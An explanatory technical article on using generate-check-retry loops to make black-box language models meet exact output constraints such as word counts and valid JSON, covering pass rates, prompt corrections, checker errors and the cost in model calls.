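# Getting a black-box language model to meet an output constraint by checking and retrying, and what it costs in model calls

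## How a generate-check-retry loop works

A generate-check-retry loop is a way to get a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to meet a fixed requirement on its output. The user's program sends a prompt, tests the reply, and asks again if the reply fails, until one passes or the attempts run out. The requirement, or constraint, must have a clear pass-or-fail test. For example, a summary must have exactly 60 words, or a reply must be valid JSON (a text format for structured data) with all the fields listed in a given schema. "Make it elegant" counts as a constraint only if the user accepts a second model's opinion as the test.

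The usual alternative is single-pass prompting, which means stating the constraint in the prompt and using the first output. This tends to fail when the requirement is exact, and text length is a well-studied example. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed poor length control to both the use of word fragments and the one-at-a-time order. A program that receives the finished draft can count its words, and the loop uses that count to decide whether to retry.

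### Models behind an interface

The loop suits black-box models, which here means models that a user can prompt and sample, but whose token probabilities and weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) the user can neither see nor change. The term comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) gives the common definition, in which users can design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, such as token probabilities, and white-box access opens everything, including the weights. The 2024 paper lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) under white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists it under grey-box. Because "black box" describes the user's access, a researcher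 can treat even a freely downloadable model as one, as Gu and colleagues did with Meta's Llama.

Users often cannot retrain a model to meet a constraint. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that companies run the most powerful models on their own clusters and let outsiders only send queries. Gu and colleagues argue that, even with access to the weights, fine-tuning a model for length takes a great deal of computing and can damage its general abilities.

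The other place to intervene would be decoding, the step that turns token probabilities into text. A user who controlled that step could rule out every token that would break a grammar and get valid output in one pass. This requires access to the token scores, which commercial interfaces have always provided inconsistently. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) reported that, at the time, GPT-4 users could raise or lower individual token scores and see the five most probable tokens, while Claude 2.1 users could do neither.

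Newer models tend to give users less control of this kind. Three settings used to be standard: temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and top_p and top_k, which restrict the choice to the likelier tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit all three for these 2026 models. The interface also returns an error if a developer tries prefilling (writing the opening words of the model's reply in advance). For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* model page allows only a temperature of 1.0. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that support for such parameters differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. On the company's forum, a developer in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that token probabilities are not supported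 for reasoning models, but still got some from GPT-5.1. Another, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, notes that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, except GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off.

These restrictions matter for anyone reusing published methods. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, ran their main experiments on Llama 3 with prefilling and a temperature of 0.7. Anyone repeating them on Claude Fable 5.2 couldn't use either setting. A basic generate-check-retry loop needs neither, since it only requires sending a prompt and reading the output.

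### Why the same prompt gives different drafts

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early in a summary can change the rest of it, so the same request may return 58 words one time and 71 the next.

A model's output can vary even at temperature 0, a setting available in some interfaces that makes the software always take the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that asking the model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The variation arises because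 the server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. Batch sizes change with the load on the server, so the user can't remove this variation by changing the prompt.

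The pass rate, p, is the probability that one draft from a given prompt meets the constraint. If a model always returned the same text for the same prompt, p would be either 0 or 1, and retrying that prompt would waste money. Because drafts vary, p is usually between 0 and 1, and a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. Changing the prompt between attempts is a separate method, and would work even on a perfectly repeatable model.

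### The loop in five steps

1. The program sends a prompt that contains the task and states the constraint.
2. The model returns a draft, or several drafts if the program has asked for several in parallel.
3. The checker, which is a program or a second model, decides whether each draft meets the constraint and, where possible, measures by how much it misses.
4. If no draft passes, the program sends a retry message, typically with an earlier draft and its measured error, and goes back to step 2.
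5. The program stops when a draft passes or when it has used up its allowance of rounds. In the second case it has to return the nearest miss or report a failure.

Suppose the task is to summarise a news article in exactly 60 words, and the first draft has 75. The checker finds that the draft is 15 words over and rejects it. The program then sends the draft back to the model with an instruction to delete 15 words because the summary is too long at 75. Gu and colleagues use much the same wording, with "add" in place of "delete" when a draft is too short. The model cuts only 11 words, so the second draft has 64. The program sends an instruction to delete four more, the third draft has exactly 60 words, and the program stops.

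The example took three calls, where a call is one request to a model that returns one output. Counting the words added no calls because ordinary code did it. The program also calculated how many words to cut, so the model only had to trim an existing text by that amount, which is easier than counting to 60 unaided. If the constraint had been 60 words give or take 10%, the 64-word draft would have passed and the third call would have been unnecessary.

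### What the user has to decide

The checker comes first because the rest of the loop depends on its result. Even a limit of sixty words needs a rule for what counts as a word. Retkowski and Waibel's counter treats each unbroken run of letters or digits as a word, so it counts "well-known" as two words, while an editor would probably count it as one. The user must also decide how close to the target is close enough. Retkowski and Waibel ask for a revision only when a summary is more than 10% off its target length, and they suggest that a looser threshold can save computing when precision matters less.

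Retry messages also vary in content. The program can resend the original prompt without mentioning earlier drafts (blind resampling), or it can give measured feedback, such as "15 words too long". Programs that give feedback also differ in how much of the history they send. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, append every earlier draft and every comment on it so that the model can see its past mistakes. Retkowski and Waibel send only the source text and the latest draft, because the history grows with each round and the version of Llama 3 they used could take in only 8,192 tokens at once.

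The number of drafts sampled in parallel in each round is called the beam width. (Beam search is a separate decoding method that extends several partial texts token by token, using token probabilities that a black-box user lacks.) The worked example had a beam width of one. With a beam width of four, the program would have measured four summaries in each round and could have built the next request on the closest. Gu and colleagues use a more elaborate rule that also weighs the quality of the text.

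Finally, the user sets the maximum number of rounds. Each retry round after the first draft is a trial, so the example used two. Gu and colleagues allowed five trials with a beam width of 16 for models they ran themselves, and 15 trials with one draft at a time for models they accessed through a paid interface, including GPT-4. Madaan and colleagues stopped after at most four rounds. Beam width and the number of trials together limit the number of model calls. A program that samples four drafts in the first round and in each of two trials makes at most 4 × 3 = 12 calls for drafts. If the checker is a model that judges every draft separately, the maximum doubles to 24 calls.

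### Scoring a set of outputs

Each draft either passes or fails the check. Comparing prompts, models or settings requires scores over many outputs, and studies of length control mostly use three such scores.

Exact match is the share of outputs whose length equals the target. Compliance is the share whose length is within a stated tolerance of the target. With a 10% tolerance and a 60-word target, outputs of 54 to 66 words comply. Average deviation is the mean of |length − target| across all outputs. The example below uses invented lengths for five summaries from each of two prompts.

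| | Lengths (target 60) | Exact match | Compliance (±10%) | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60, 57, 66, 60, 75 | 40% | 80% | 4.8 words |
| Prompt B | 61, 62, 59, 61, 62 | 0% | 100% | 1.4 words |

For prompt A, two of the five lengths are exactly 60, and four lie between 54 and 66. The distances from 60 are 0, 3, 6, 0 and 15, which add up to 24 and average 4.8. More than half of the total comes from the 75-word draft.

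Prompt B scores much better on two of the measures, but its exact match is 0%. An editor with a little room to spare on the page would choose B. Someone filling a form that requires exactly 60 words would get nothing usable from it on the first attempt, although every draft is within two words of passing. An exact match of 0% can mean wild misses or very near ones, and it takes one of the other two scores to tell them apart. But average deviation depends on scale, as Retkowski and Waibel point out, so an error of five words is large in a 50-word summary and small in a 200-word summary.

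The names of these scores vary between papers. Retkowski and Waibel call average deviation "length deviation", and Gu and colleagues call it L1. Gu and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean exact match when the target is a single number, but in their tests with a maximum length it counts every output under the limit. Over a large number of first drafts, the exact match score estimates the pass rate p if the checker accepts only 60 words, and the compliance score estimates it if the checker accepts 54 to 66.

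### Where the method came from

The checking part of the loop is older than the retrying part. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, described a system for programming contests that sampled up to a million candidate programs for a single problem. The system ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement, discarded those that failed, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. The model received no feedback about its failures. AlphaCode's developers had trained the model themselves, so it was not a black box to them, but the same filtering would work with a black-box model because it needs only finished programs and a way to run them.

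A year later, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and uses that feedback as the retry message to revise the draft, with no further training. The feedback is the model's own judgment, for example that a piece of code is slow because it uses brute force, so it can be wrong. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) groups Self-Refine with other methods that use extra computation when the model is in use.

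In December 2024, Gu and colleagues used a classic statistical sampling algorithm to combine repeated sampling with a measured error in text length. They published the work in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. Also in 2025, Retkowski and Waibel developed a similar loop in plainer terms, crediting AlphaCode for the filtering and Self-Refine, among others, for the revisions. They thought the loop was particularly useful for length because refinement schemes typically have poor feedback, whereas a program can count words exactly.

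## Measuring what a single prompt achieves

A user first needs to know the pass rate p of the plain instruction without retries. If 95% of first drafts pass, a checker and an occasional second attempt are enough. If 30% pass, most tasks will need more than one call. If 1% pass, resending the same prompt will rarely work, and the user has to change the instruction or tell the model how far off its draft was. Published pass rates are only a rough guide, because p varies with the model, the unit of length, the target, the tolerance and the wording of the prompt.

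### Running a pilot test

A pilot test needs perhaps 100 inputs of the kind the program will handle later, such as news articles. The user sends each one once, with the prompt and settings planned for real use, and runs the checker on every reply. The share of replies that pass is the estimate of p. Saving the measured lengths also helps, because drafts that are mostly too long need a different fix from drafts that are sometimes too long and sometimes too short.

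A pass rate estimated from 100 prompts is imprecise. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of prompts. If 50 of 100 drafts pass, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 40% to 60%. Halving its width takes 400 prompts. The formula works badly for rates near 0 or 100%, where the Wilson interval, a standard alternative in statistics software, is safer. For 8 passes in 100, the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 15%. A user who kept resending the prompt would need an average of 25 drafts per success at 4% and about seven at 15%, so a 100-prompt test leaves the expected number of model calls uncertain by a factor of more than three.

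A pilot with no passes doesn't show that p is zero. If the true rate is 0.8%, the chance that 100 drafts all fail is 0.992^100, or about 45%.

Each target needs its own pilot. In the table below, one model met a 50-word target 79.7% of the time and a 200-word target 26.8% of the time. A pilot split evenly between the two targets would have given a rate of about 53%, which is wrong for both.

Sampling the same prompt several times adds less information than using new prompts, since drafts for one article tend to pass or fail together. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 100 short questions, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers per question. To allow for similarity between answers to the same question, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions with all three answers attached.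 They also ran their standard wording twice, and the pooled rate for eleven models was 49.5% in one run and 49.2% in the other. Single models can vary more. DeepSeek Chat scored 36.3% and 34.0% in those two runs but 49.3% in another part of the study with the same questions and wording, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The name "deepseek-chat" is an alias, which a provider can point to a different model, so it makes sense to repeat a pilot from time to time.

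You can learn very little about a prompt from one trial output. NC Bench (2026), a website that publishes individual test runs, prompted Claude Opus 5 to write the opening of a murder mystery in which every sentence has exactly 20 words. One run scored 96.07% for matching the word count, and a second run on the same day with the same prompt scored 51.23%. Neither score is a pass rate, and a strict checker would have rejected both texts.

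### How the rate depends on the unit and the target

The most detailed figures come from Retkowski and Waibel, who had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, summarise 19,299 video transcripts. Summaries with a word, character or token target passed if they came within 10% of it, but sentence and bullet-point counts had to match exactly.

| Target | Pass rate | Average length produced |
|---|---|---|
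| 50 words | 79.7% | 49.6 words |
| 100 words | 84.0% | 97.9 words |
| 150 words | 55.6% | 136.9 words |
| 200 words | 26.8% | 169.8 words |
| 150 characters | 7.0% | 269 characters |
| 300 characters | 23.8% | 386 characters |
| 500 characters | 26.4% | 479 characters |
| 50 tokens | 0.8% | 136 tokens |
| 100 tokens | 8.1% | 162 tokens |
| 200 tokens | 24.1% | 218 tokens |
| 1 sentence | 99.2% | 1.01 sentences |
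| 8 sentences | 84.6% | 7.88 sentences |
| 8 bullet points | 98.8% | 8.00 bullet points |

The summaries missed their targets in two ways. With a target of 50 tokens, they averaged 136, nearly three times the target, and quadrupling the target to 200 raised the average only to 218, so the requested number had little effect on length. With a target of 500 characters, the average was within 5% of the target, but individual lengths varied so widely that about three-quarters of the summaries failed.

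Specifying a number of sentences does little to fix the length of a text. The model's one-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while sentences in its eight-sentence summaries averaged 22. Adjectives are even vaguer. When asked for a "brief" summary, the model wrote 136 words on average, with a standard deviation of 50, compared with 162 words when the prompt didn't mention length.

Results for one model do not carry over reliably to another. Retkowski and Waibel also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which met the 200-word target 67.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for its predecessor, but met the 50-token target only 0.1% of the time. Mistral Nemo, also from 2024, met the 50-word target only 14.5% of the time because it tended to write too much.

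When the requirement is an exact word count, success rates fall much further. Gu and colleagues asked for news summaries with the same number of words as a reference summary. With a plain instruction, Llama 3.1 8B matched the count 7.7% of the time and GPT-4 15.7%. The misses were small, averaging 3.9 words for Llama 3.1 and 2.1 for GPT-4. These rates may understate how often the models followed the instruction, because the prompt asked for that many words "or less" but the scoring counted shorter summaries as failures.

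A maximum is usually much easier to meet, since any shorter reply also passes. In the same study, Llama 3.1 met an upper word limit 91.6% of the time on a set of general instructions, though GPT-4 was an odd exception at 37.2%. If a text only needs to fit in a box, it therefore makes sense to state a maximum and check for that.

The broadest comparison is *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested 26 models in English and Chinese on ten targets from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), phrasing each target as an exact length, a maximum and a minimum. For exact lengths, a perfect match scores 100, and the score drops faster when the output is too short than when it is too long. An output 10% too short gets 61 points, and one 10% too long gets 82. The score is therefore not a pass rate, and a model could average 80 without a single exact match.

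Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 when asked for an exact length. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), scored highest, at 75.4, and missed the target by 13% on average. GPT-4o scored 49.1 and missed by 31%, but it scored 97.0 when the same numbers were upper limits. Scores fell as targets grew. o3-mini scored above 80 for targets up to 128 words, but no model consistently scored above 40 for targets of 4,096 words or more.

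The two studies disagree about whether a long source text makes the constraint harder to meet. Retkowski and Waibel found almost no effect with Llama 3. In LIFEBench, 21 of the 26 models scored lower when continuing a text as the input grew from under 1,000 words to over 5,000. The tasks differ, and Retkowski and Waibel had to cut their longest transcripts to fit Llama 3's small context window, so they did not test very long inputs. A pilot should include some of the longest documents the program will handle.

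### Models from 2026

All the rates above for texts of 50 words or more are for models released by 2025. For newer models, the best evidence is on very short answers. In June 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested models with the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", where N was between 5 and 12. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 82.3% of the time, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off 62.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.3%, and Mistral Small 24.7%.

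Even capable recent models often miscounted the words in a single short sentence, though usually by very little. The average miss across eleven models was 0.71 words. Sonnet 4.6 passed every time when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable. These rates can't be assumed to hold for a 60-word summary, which gives a model many more chances to miscount.

Reasoning probably raises the rates. With reasoning on, the murder-mystery prompt scored 100% in one NC Bench run and 88.89% in another, but four runs, two with reasoning and two without, are too few for a conclusion. LIFEBench describes the likely mechanism. In its reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a draft, counted the words and revised, which helped somewhat with short targets and failed with long ones. The two NC Bench runs with reasoning cost about 6 and 8 cents, against 1 cent for each run without it.

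A pass rate near zero may have nothing to do with the model's ability. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, two Gemini models returned about three words whatever the target. The researchers could not rule out that their own software had extracted the replies wrongly, and left both models out of the main analysis. In a separate test that required replies to be valid JSON and nothing else, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0%, while DeepSeek Chat scored 70.7%. Almost all the failures across six models were replies the parser could not read, and hardly any had the wrong fields. It helps to read a few rejected drafts before accepting such a rate, because a stray line of introduction is much easier to fix than a model that can't write JSON.

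### Why models miss

One likely cause is that models are poor judges of how much they have written. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 1,000 summaries of US government reports, with random targets between 100 and 400 tokens. They gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. All three models estimated the length of longer texts less accurately, and also missed the requested length by more. The same happened when length was measured in words or sentences.

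Llama 3.1 was better at estimating word counts than token counts, and with a plain prompt it also came within ten words of its target more often (14.3%) than within ten tokens (5.9%). But the better unit depends on the model. Qwen3-8B came within ten tokens 15.2% of the time and within ten words only 6.1%.

LIFEBench included a similar check, in which each model had to end its reply with its word count. Models that overshot short targets tended to report too few words, and those that fell short of long targets tended to report too many. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the target number regardless of how many words it had written. A model's reported word count therefore can't replace an actual count.

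These experiments show that bad counting and bad length control occur together, but not whether bad counting is the cause. A training experiment offers somewhat better evidence. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) rewarded four small models for hitting length targets and also trained them to count the words in their own outputs. Their scores on length benchmarks rose by 20.92 points on average, and were 4.59 points higher than with the strongest reward-based comparison method. Counting practice seems to help, though most of the gain could have come from the rewards alone.

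Models carry some information about length internally. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, estimated the number of tokens remaining in a reply from a weighted sum of the model's activations. When the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to reconsider, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could also make replies longer or shorter by adjusting the activations. But a rough estimate of the remaining length is different from a word count, and a black-box user can't access the activations.

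### Corrections that need no extra call

Some changes to the prompt raise p at no additional cost per draft, so it makes sense to try them before paying for retries.

The simplest change is to reword the instruction. Zhan and colleagues compared "Answer using exactly N words" with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Across nine models, the second version lowered the pass rate from 54.9% to 36.7%, and for Claude Opus 4.8 from 80.7% to 35.7%. Another version, "Avoid using any number of words other than N", made little difference for Opus 4.8 but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 54.7% to 4.7%. A short, positive instruction is a sensible default, and a pilot can compare two or three alternatives. The best-scoring version then needs a second test on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably inflated by chance.

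Another correction is to convert the target into a unit the model handles better. Retkowski and Waibel found that Llama 3's summaries averaged 6.31 characters per word, counting spaces and punctuation. For a limit of 300 characters, the prompt therefore asks for 48 words (300 ÷ 6.31 = 47.5), while the checker still counts characters. The resulting summaries averaged 45.6 words and 293 characters, and the pass rate rose from 23.8% to 66.2%.

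For tokens, the factor was 0.798 words per token, so a target of 50 tokens becomes 40 words. (The paper's text gives the unit as tokens per word, but its calculations use words per token.) The last column of the table adds target shifting, explained below.

| Real target | Words requested after conversion | Plain prompt | Converted | Converted and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 characters | 24 | 7.0% | 52.1% | 4.3% |
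| 300 characters | 48 | 23.8% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| 500 characters | 79 | 26.4% | 61.6% | 65.0% |
| 50 tokens | 40 | 0.8% | 51.8% | 51.5% |
| 100 tokens | 80 | 8.1% | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| 150 tokens | 120 | 21.7% | 43.1% | 61.0% |
| 200 tokens | 160 | 24.1% | 26.9% | 57.0% |

The factors also worked on news articles, where conversion raised the pass rate at 150 characters from 24.0% to 65.6%. But the factors are averages, and short summaries tend to use longer words. The 24-word summaries of transcripts averaged 162 characters, or about 6.7 per word, so asking for 22 or 23 words would have produced summaries closer to 150 characters. A user can calculate a better factor from the pilot drafts.

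Conversion brings along any weakness the model has in the new unit. At 200 tokens it hardly helped, because the request became 160 words and Llama 3 tends to fall short at that length. The remedy for a consistent error like this is to shift the target, asking for more than the real target when drafts run short and less when they run long. Retkowski and Waibel fitted a curve to summaries with random targets between 25 and 300 words. For a real target of W words, the prompt asks for

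23.79 + 0.000043W + 0.01226W² − 0.000033W³

words. For W = 200 this gives 250. The model then wrote 209 words on average instead of 170, and the pass rate rose from 26.8% to 49.5%.

At 100 words the same formula lowered the pass rate from 84.0% to 61.7%. It raised the request to 113 words, although the model was already averaging 97.9. At 150 words it moved the average from 137, just above the bottom of the accepted range, to 164, just below the top, and the pass rate fell from 55.6% to 49.3%. The worst result came from combining the formula with conversion at 150 characters. It raised the request from 24 words, just outside the range it was fitted on, to 30, and only 4.3% of summaries passed.

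It is safer to shift only the targets where the pilot shows a clear bias, and to use the pilot's own figures. If a request for 200 words yields 170, a first guess is to request 200 × 200/170, or about 235. The published averages for requests of 188 and 250 words suggest that about 237 would have been right for Llama 3.

Shifting the average length doesn't reduce the spread around it. After the correction for a 200-word target, lengths had a standard deviation of about 30 words, while the tolerance was 20 words either way. If the lengths follow a bell curve, only about half the drafts would be in range even with the average exactly on target, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Raising that rate requires a method that works on individual drafts, such as sampling several and keeping the one closest to the target.

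Prefilling makes output lengths vary less, on models that still allow it. Retkowski and Waibel began the reply with a restatement of the length requirement. For 50-word summaries at a temperature of 0.7, this raised Llama 3's pass rate only from 75.6% to 79.7%, but it cut the standard deviation from 16.6 words to 4.9 by removing most of the very long summaries. The first table shows rates with prefilling, so its 79.7% is slightly better than a user would get from the instruction alone. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 without prefilling raised the pass rate almost as much, to 79.2%. If a model allows neither prefilling nor a change in temperature, users can only change the prompt, by rewording it or by using conversion, shifting or countdown prompts (countdown prompts have the model number its words as it writes).

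## Writing the check

A better prompt raises the share of good drafts, but the program still has to pick them out, and it can make two kinds of error. A false accept occurs when a draft that breaks the constraint passes the check and reaches the user. A false reject occurs when a draft that meets the constraint fails the check, which wastes the model call that produced it. Computer scientists call a checker sound if it never makes a false accept.

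### What the checker should return

For a word count, the checker should return a signed error along with its verdict, so that +15 means 15 words too many and −4 means four too few. The 36 checking programs in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used a slightly less informative format, a verdict and a score from 0 to 1. A 48-word text with a target of 50 words failed with a score of about 0.96. Such a score can be used to rank drafts, but it doesn't show whether a draft needs more words or fewer.

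For JSON, a parser first checks whether the reply is valid JSON. A schema validator then lists missing fields and values of the wrong type, and the retry message can include that list instead of a signed error.

Code is harder to check, because a test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained no decimals. A test suite is therefore a sound check that a program passes those tests, but not that the program is correct.

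Some requirements, such as a polite tone, need a model's judgment, but code can still check other constraints in the same instruction. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built a system that splits an instruction into separate constraints. It writes a small Python program for each constraint that code can test, such as the presence of a keyword, and asks a model about the rest. On a benchmark of 820 labelled examples, the system did significantly better than models that judged replies directly. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) divides the checks similarly, using GPT-4o-mini to judge meaning, and reports an agreement of 0.82 between that judge and human annotators.

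When a model judges the output, the verdict also depends on which model is used. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares plans that three models wrote for the same 30 programming problems. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans ranked above Flash's own. With Pro as judge, Flash's plans ranked above Pro's. The number of replies that parsed as JSON (29 for Pro, 30 for Flash and 20 for a third model, Kimi-K3) was the same whichever model judged the plans.

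### Counting as the final reader will count

Even a program can give the wrong answer if it defines a term differently than the reader does. Here are three word counts for the sentence "The state-of-the-art model doesn't cost £3.50 — it's free."

| Rule | Words |
|---|---|
| Every run of letters or digits is a word | 14 |
| Everything between two spaces is a word | 9 |
| An editor counting by eye | 8 |

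Retkowski and Waibel's counter follows the first rule, which splits "doesn't" and "£3.50" as well as hyphenated words. Splitting at spaces keeps these together but counts a dash with spaces around it as a word. In code, "total(x,y)" is three words under the first rule and one under the second. A loop that checks for exactly 60 words using the wrong rule can return texts of the wrong length.

Other units can also be miscounted. Many emoji count as one character in Python and two in JavaScript, so a Python checker can approve a text that a web form rejects. Token counts depend on the model, because model families split text differently. Retkowski and Waibel's bullet-point counter looks for the character "•", so it would find no bullet points in a list that uses hyphens. They avoided the problem by starting the model's reply with that symbol. The safest choice is to run the same counting code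 as the form or publishing system that will receive the text.

The checker also has to find the answer within the reply. Vasileva told models to put the answer between tags, and the checking software used the last tagged passage in case a model had revised its answer. It also removed the symbols for bold, italics and headings. If the tags were missing, it checked the whole reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags only 47% of the time, so any reasoning it wrote around an untagged answer was checked too.

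Strict matching produces false rejects. *TinyV* (2025) finds that rule-based checkers for mathematics often reject correct answers, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In one group of problems, the false-reject ratio was above 50%. Before using a checker in a loop, it makes sense to test it on a few dozen hand-labelled texts, including some just inside and just outside the limit.

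### Choosing a tolerance

The tolerance should depend on how the output will be used. If a form rejects anything over 60 words but accepts less, the checker might allow 54 to 60 words, rather than 60 give or take 10%. If the tolerance is narrower than necessary, fewer outputs pass and more model calls are needed. The table below gives estimated pass rates for Llama 3 8B, calculated from Retkowski and Waibel's published averages and standard deviations, assuming that lengths follow a bell curve. The 200-word column is for the shifted prompt, which asks for 250 words.

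| Tolerance | 50-word target | 200-word target |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8% | 1% |
| ±5% | 39% | 26% |
| ±10% | 74% | 49% |
| ±20% | 97% | 80% |

The ±10% estimates are close to the measured rates, if a little low for the 50-word target. For a 50-word summary, accepting 48 to 52 words instead of exactly 50 cuts the average number of drafts needed from about 12 to between two and three. Widening the tolerance from ±10% to ±20% saves much less, because most drafts already pass at ±10%. A wider tolerance also does little when the model's average length is far from the target. Few of Llama 3's attempts at 50 tokens would pass even if the check accepted 40 to 60.

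Each additional requirement in the check also lowers the pass rate, so it is better to leave out any that nobody will miss. Vasileva gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints at a time. Even GPT-5.5, which did best, met all of them less than half the time once there were seven.

### What checker errors do to the result

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a share a of the drafts that break the constraint, and wrongly rejects a share r of the drafts that meet it. If the pass rate is p, then out of all drafts a share p(1 − r) are good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a are bad and accepted. The share of accepted drafts that truly pass is therefore

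p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a).

If p = 0.08, a = 0.05 and r = 0.10, then 80 of 1,000 drafts meet the constraint, and the checker accepts 72 of them. It also accepts 46 of the 920 bad drafts. The checker judges about 95% of all drafts correctly, but only 72 of the 118 it accepts (61%) are good, because there are so many more bad drafts than good ones.

Reducing false accepts helps most. Lowering a to 0.01 raises the share of accepted drafts that are good to 89%, whereas removing all false rejects raises it only to 63%. If the checker is sound, a is zero and every accepted draft is good, whatever the value of r. A false-reject rate of 10% then only raises the average number of drafts from 12.5 to 13.9. Improving the prompt also helps. If p rises to 0.5 with the original error rates, the share is 95%.

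More retries do not raise the 61%. Let s be the probability that the checker accepts any one draft, here 0.118. The probability that draft number k is the first one accepted, and is good, is (1 − s)^(k−1) × p(1 − r). Adding this up over N drafts gives

(p(1 − r)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the probability that the checker accepts one of up to N drafts. Dividing by it leaves the original formula, p(1 − r)/s, which does not contain N.

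| Drafts allowed | Good draft delivered | Bad draft delivered | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 4.6% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 43.6% | 27.9% | 28.5% |
| 50 | 60.9% | 38.9% | 0.2% |

Extra drafts raise the chance that the user gets a result, but good and bad results become more likely in the same proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same limit for a program that picks at random among the accepted drafts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the limit on 144 pairings of a problem-solving model with an answer-checking model. The formula predicted the improvement better with ten attempts than with three, as expected for a long-run limit.

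The calculation assumes that p is the same for every input. If it varies, retrying can lower the share of accepted drafts that are good. Suppose half the articles have a pass rate of 15% and the other half 1%, which keeps the average at 8%. With one draft each, 61% of accepted drafts are good. With unlimited retries, every article eventually yields an accepted draft, but only 46% of them are good (76% for the easy articles and 15% for the hard ones). Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect with programming problems, where models solved the easy problems within a few attempts and later attempts went to hard problems, on which false accepts were more likely. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test.

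The error rates also depend on the model that writes the drafts. Iyengar found that a standard set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Better models evidently make subtler mistakes. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more often correct, because it wrote far fewer wrong ones. Anyone who switches models should measure the checker's error rates again.

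### Using a model as the checker

The best-known measurements of a model checking its own work are of GPT-4. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used puzzles whose answers a program can check. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour a network of points so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and objects.

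They first measured how often GPT-4 misjudged proposed solutions, using 500 to 4,100 solutions per puzzle. They then had it attempt 100 problems of each kind, checking and revising its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison run, a sound program checked the answers instead and returned the first error it found to GPT-4.

| Puzzle | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Solved at first attempt | Solved with self-checking | Solved with sound checker |
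|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 8% |

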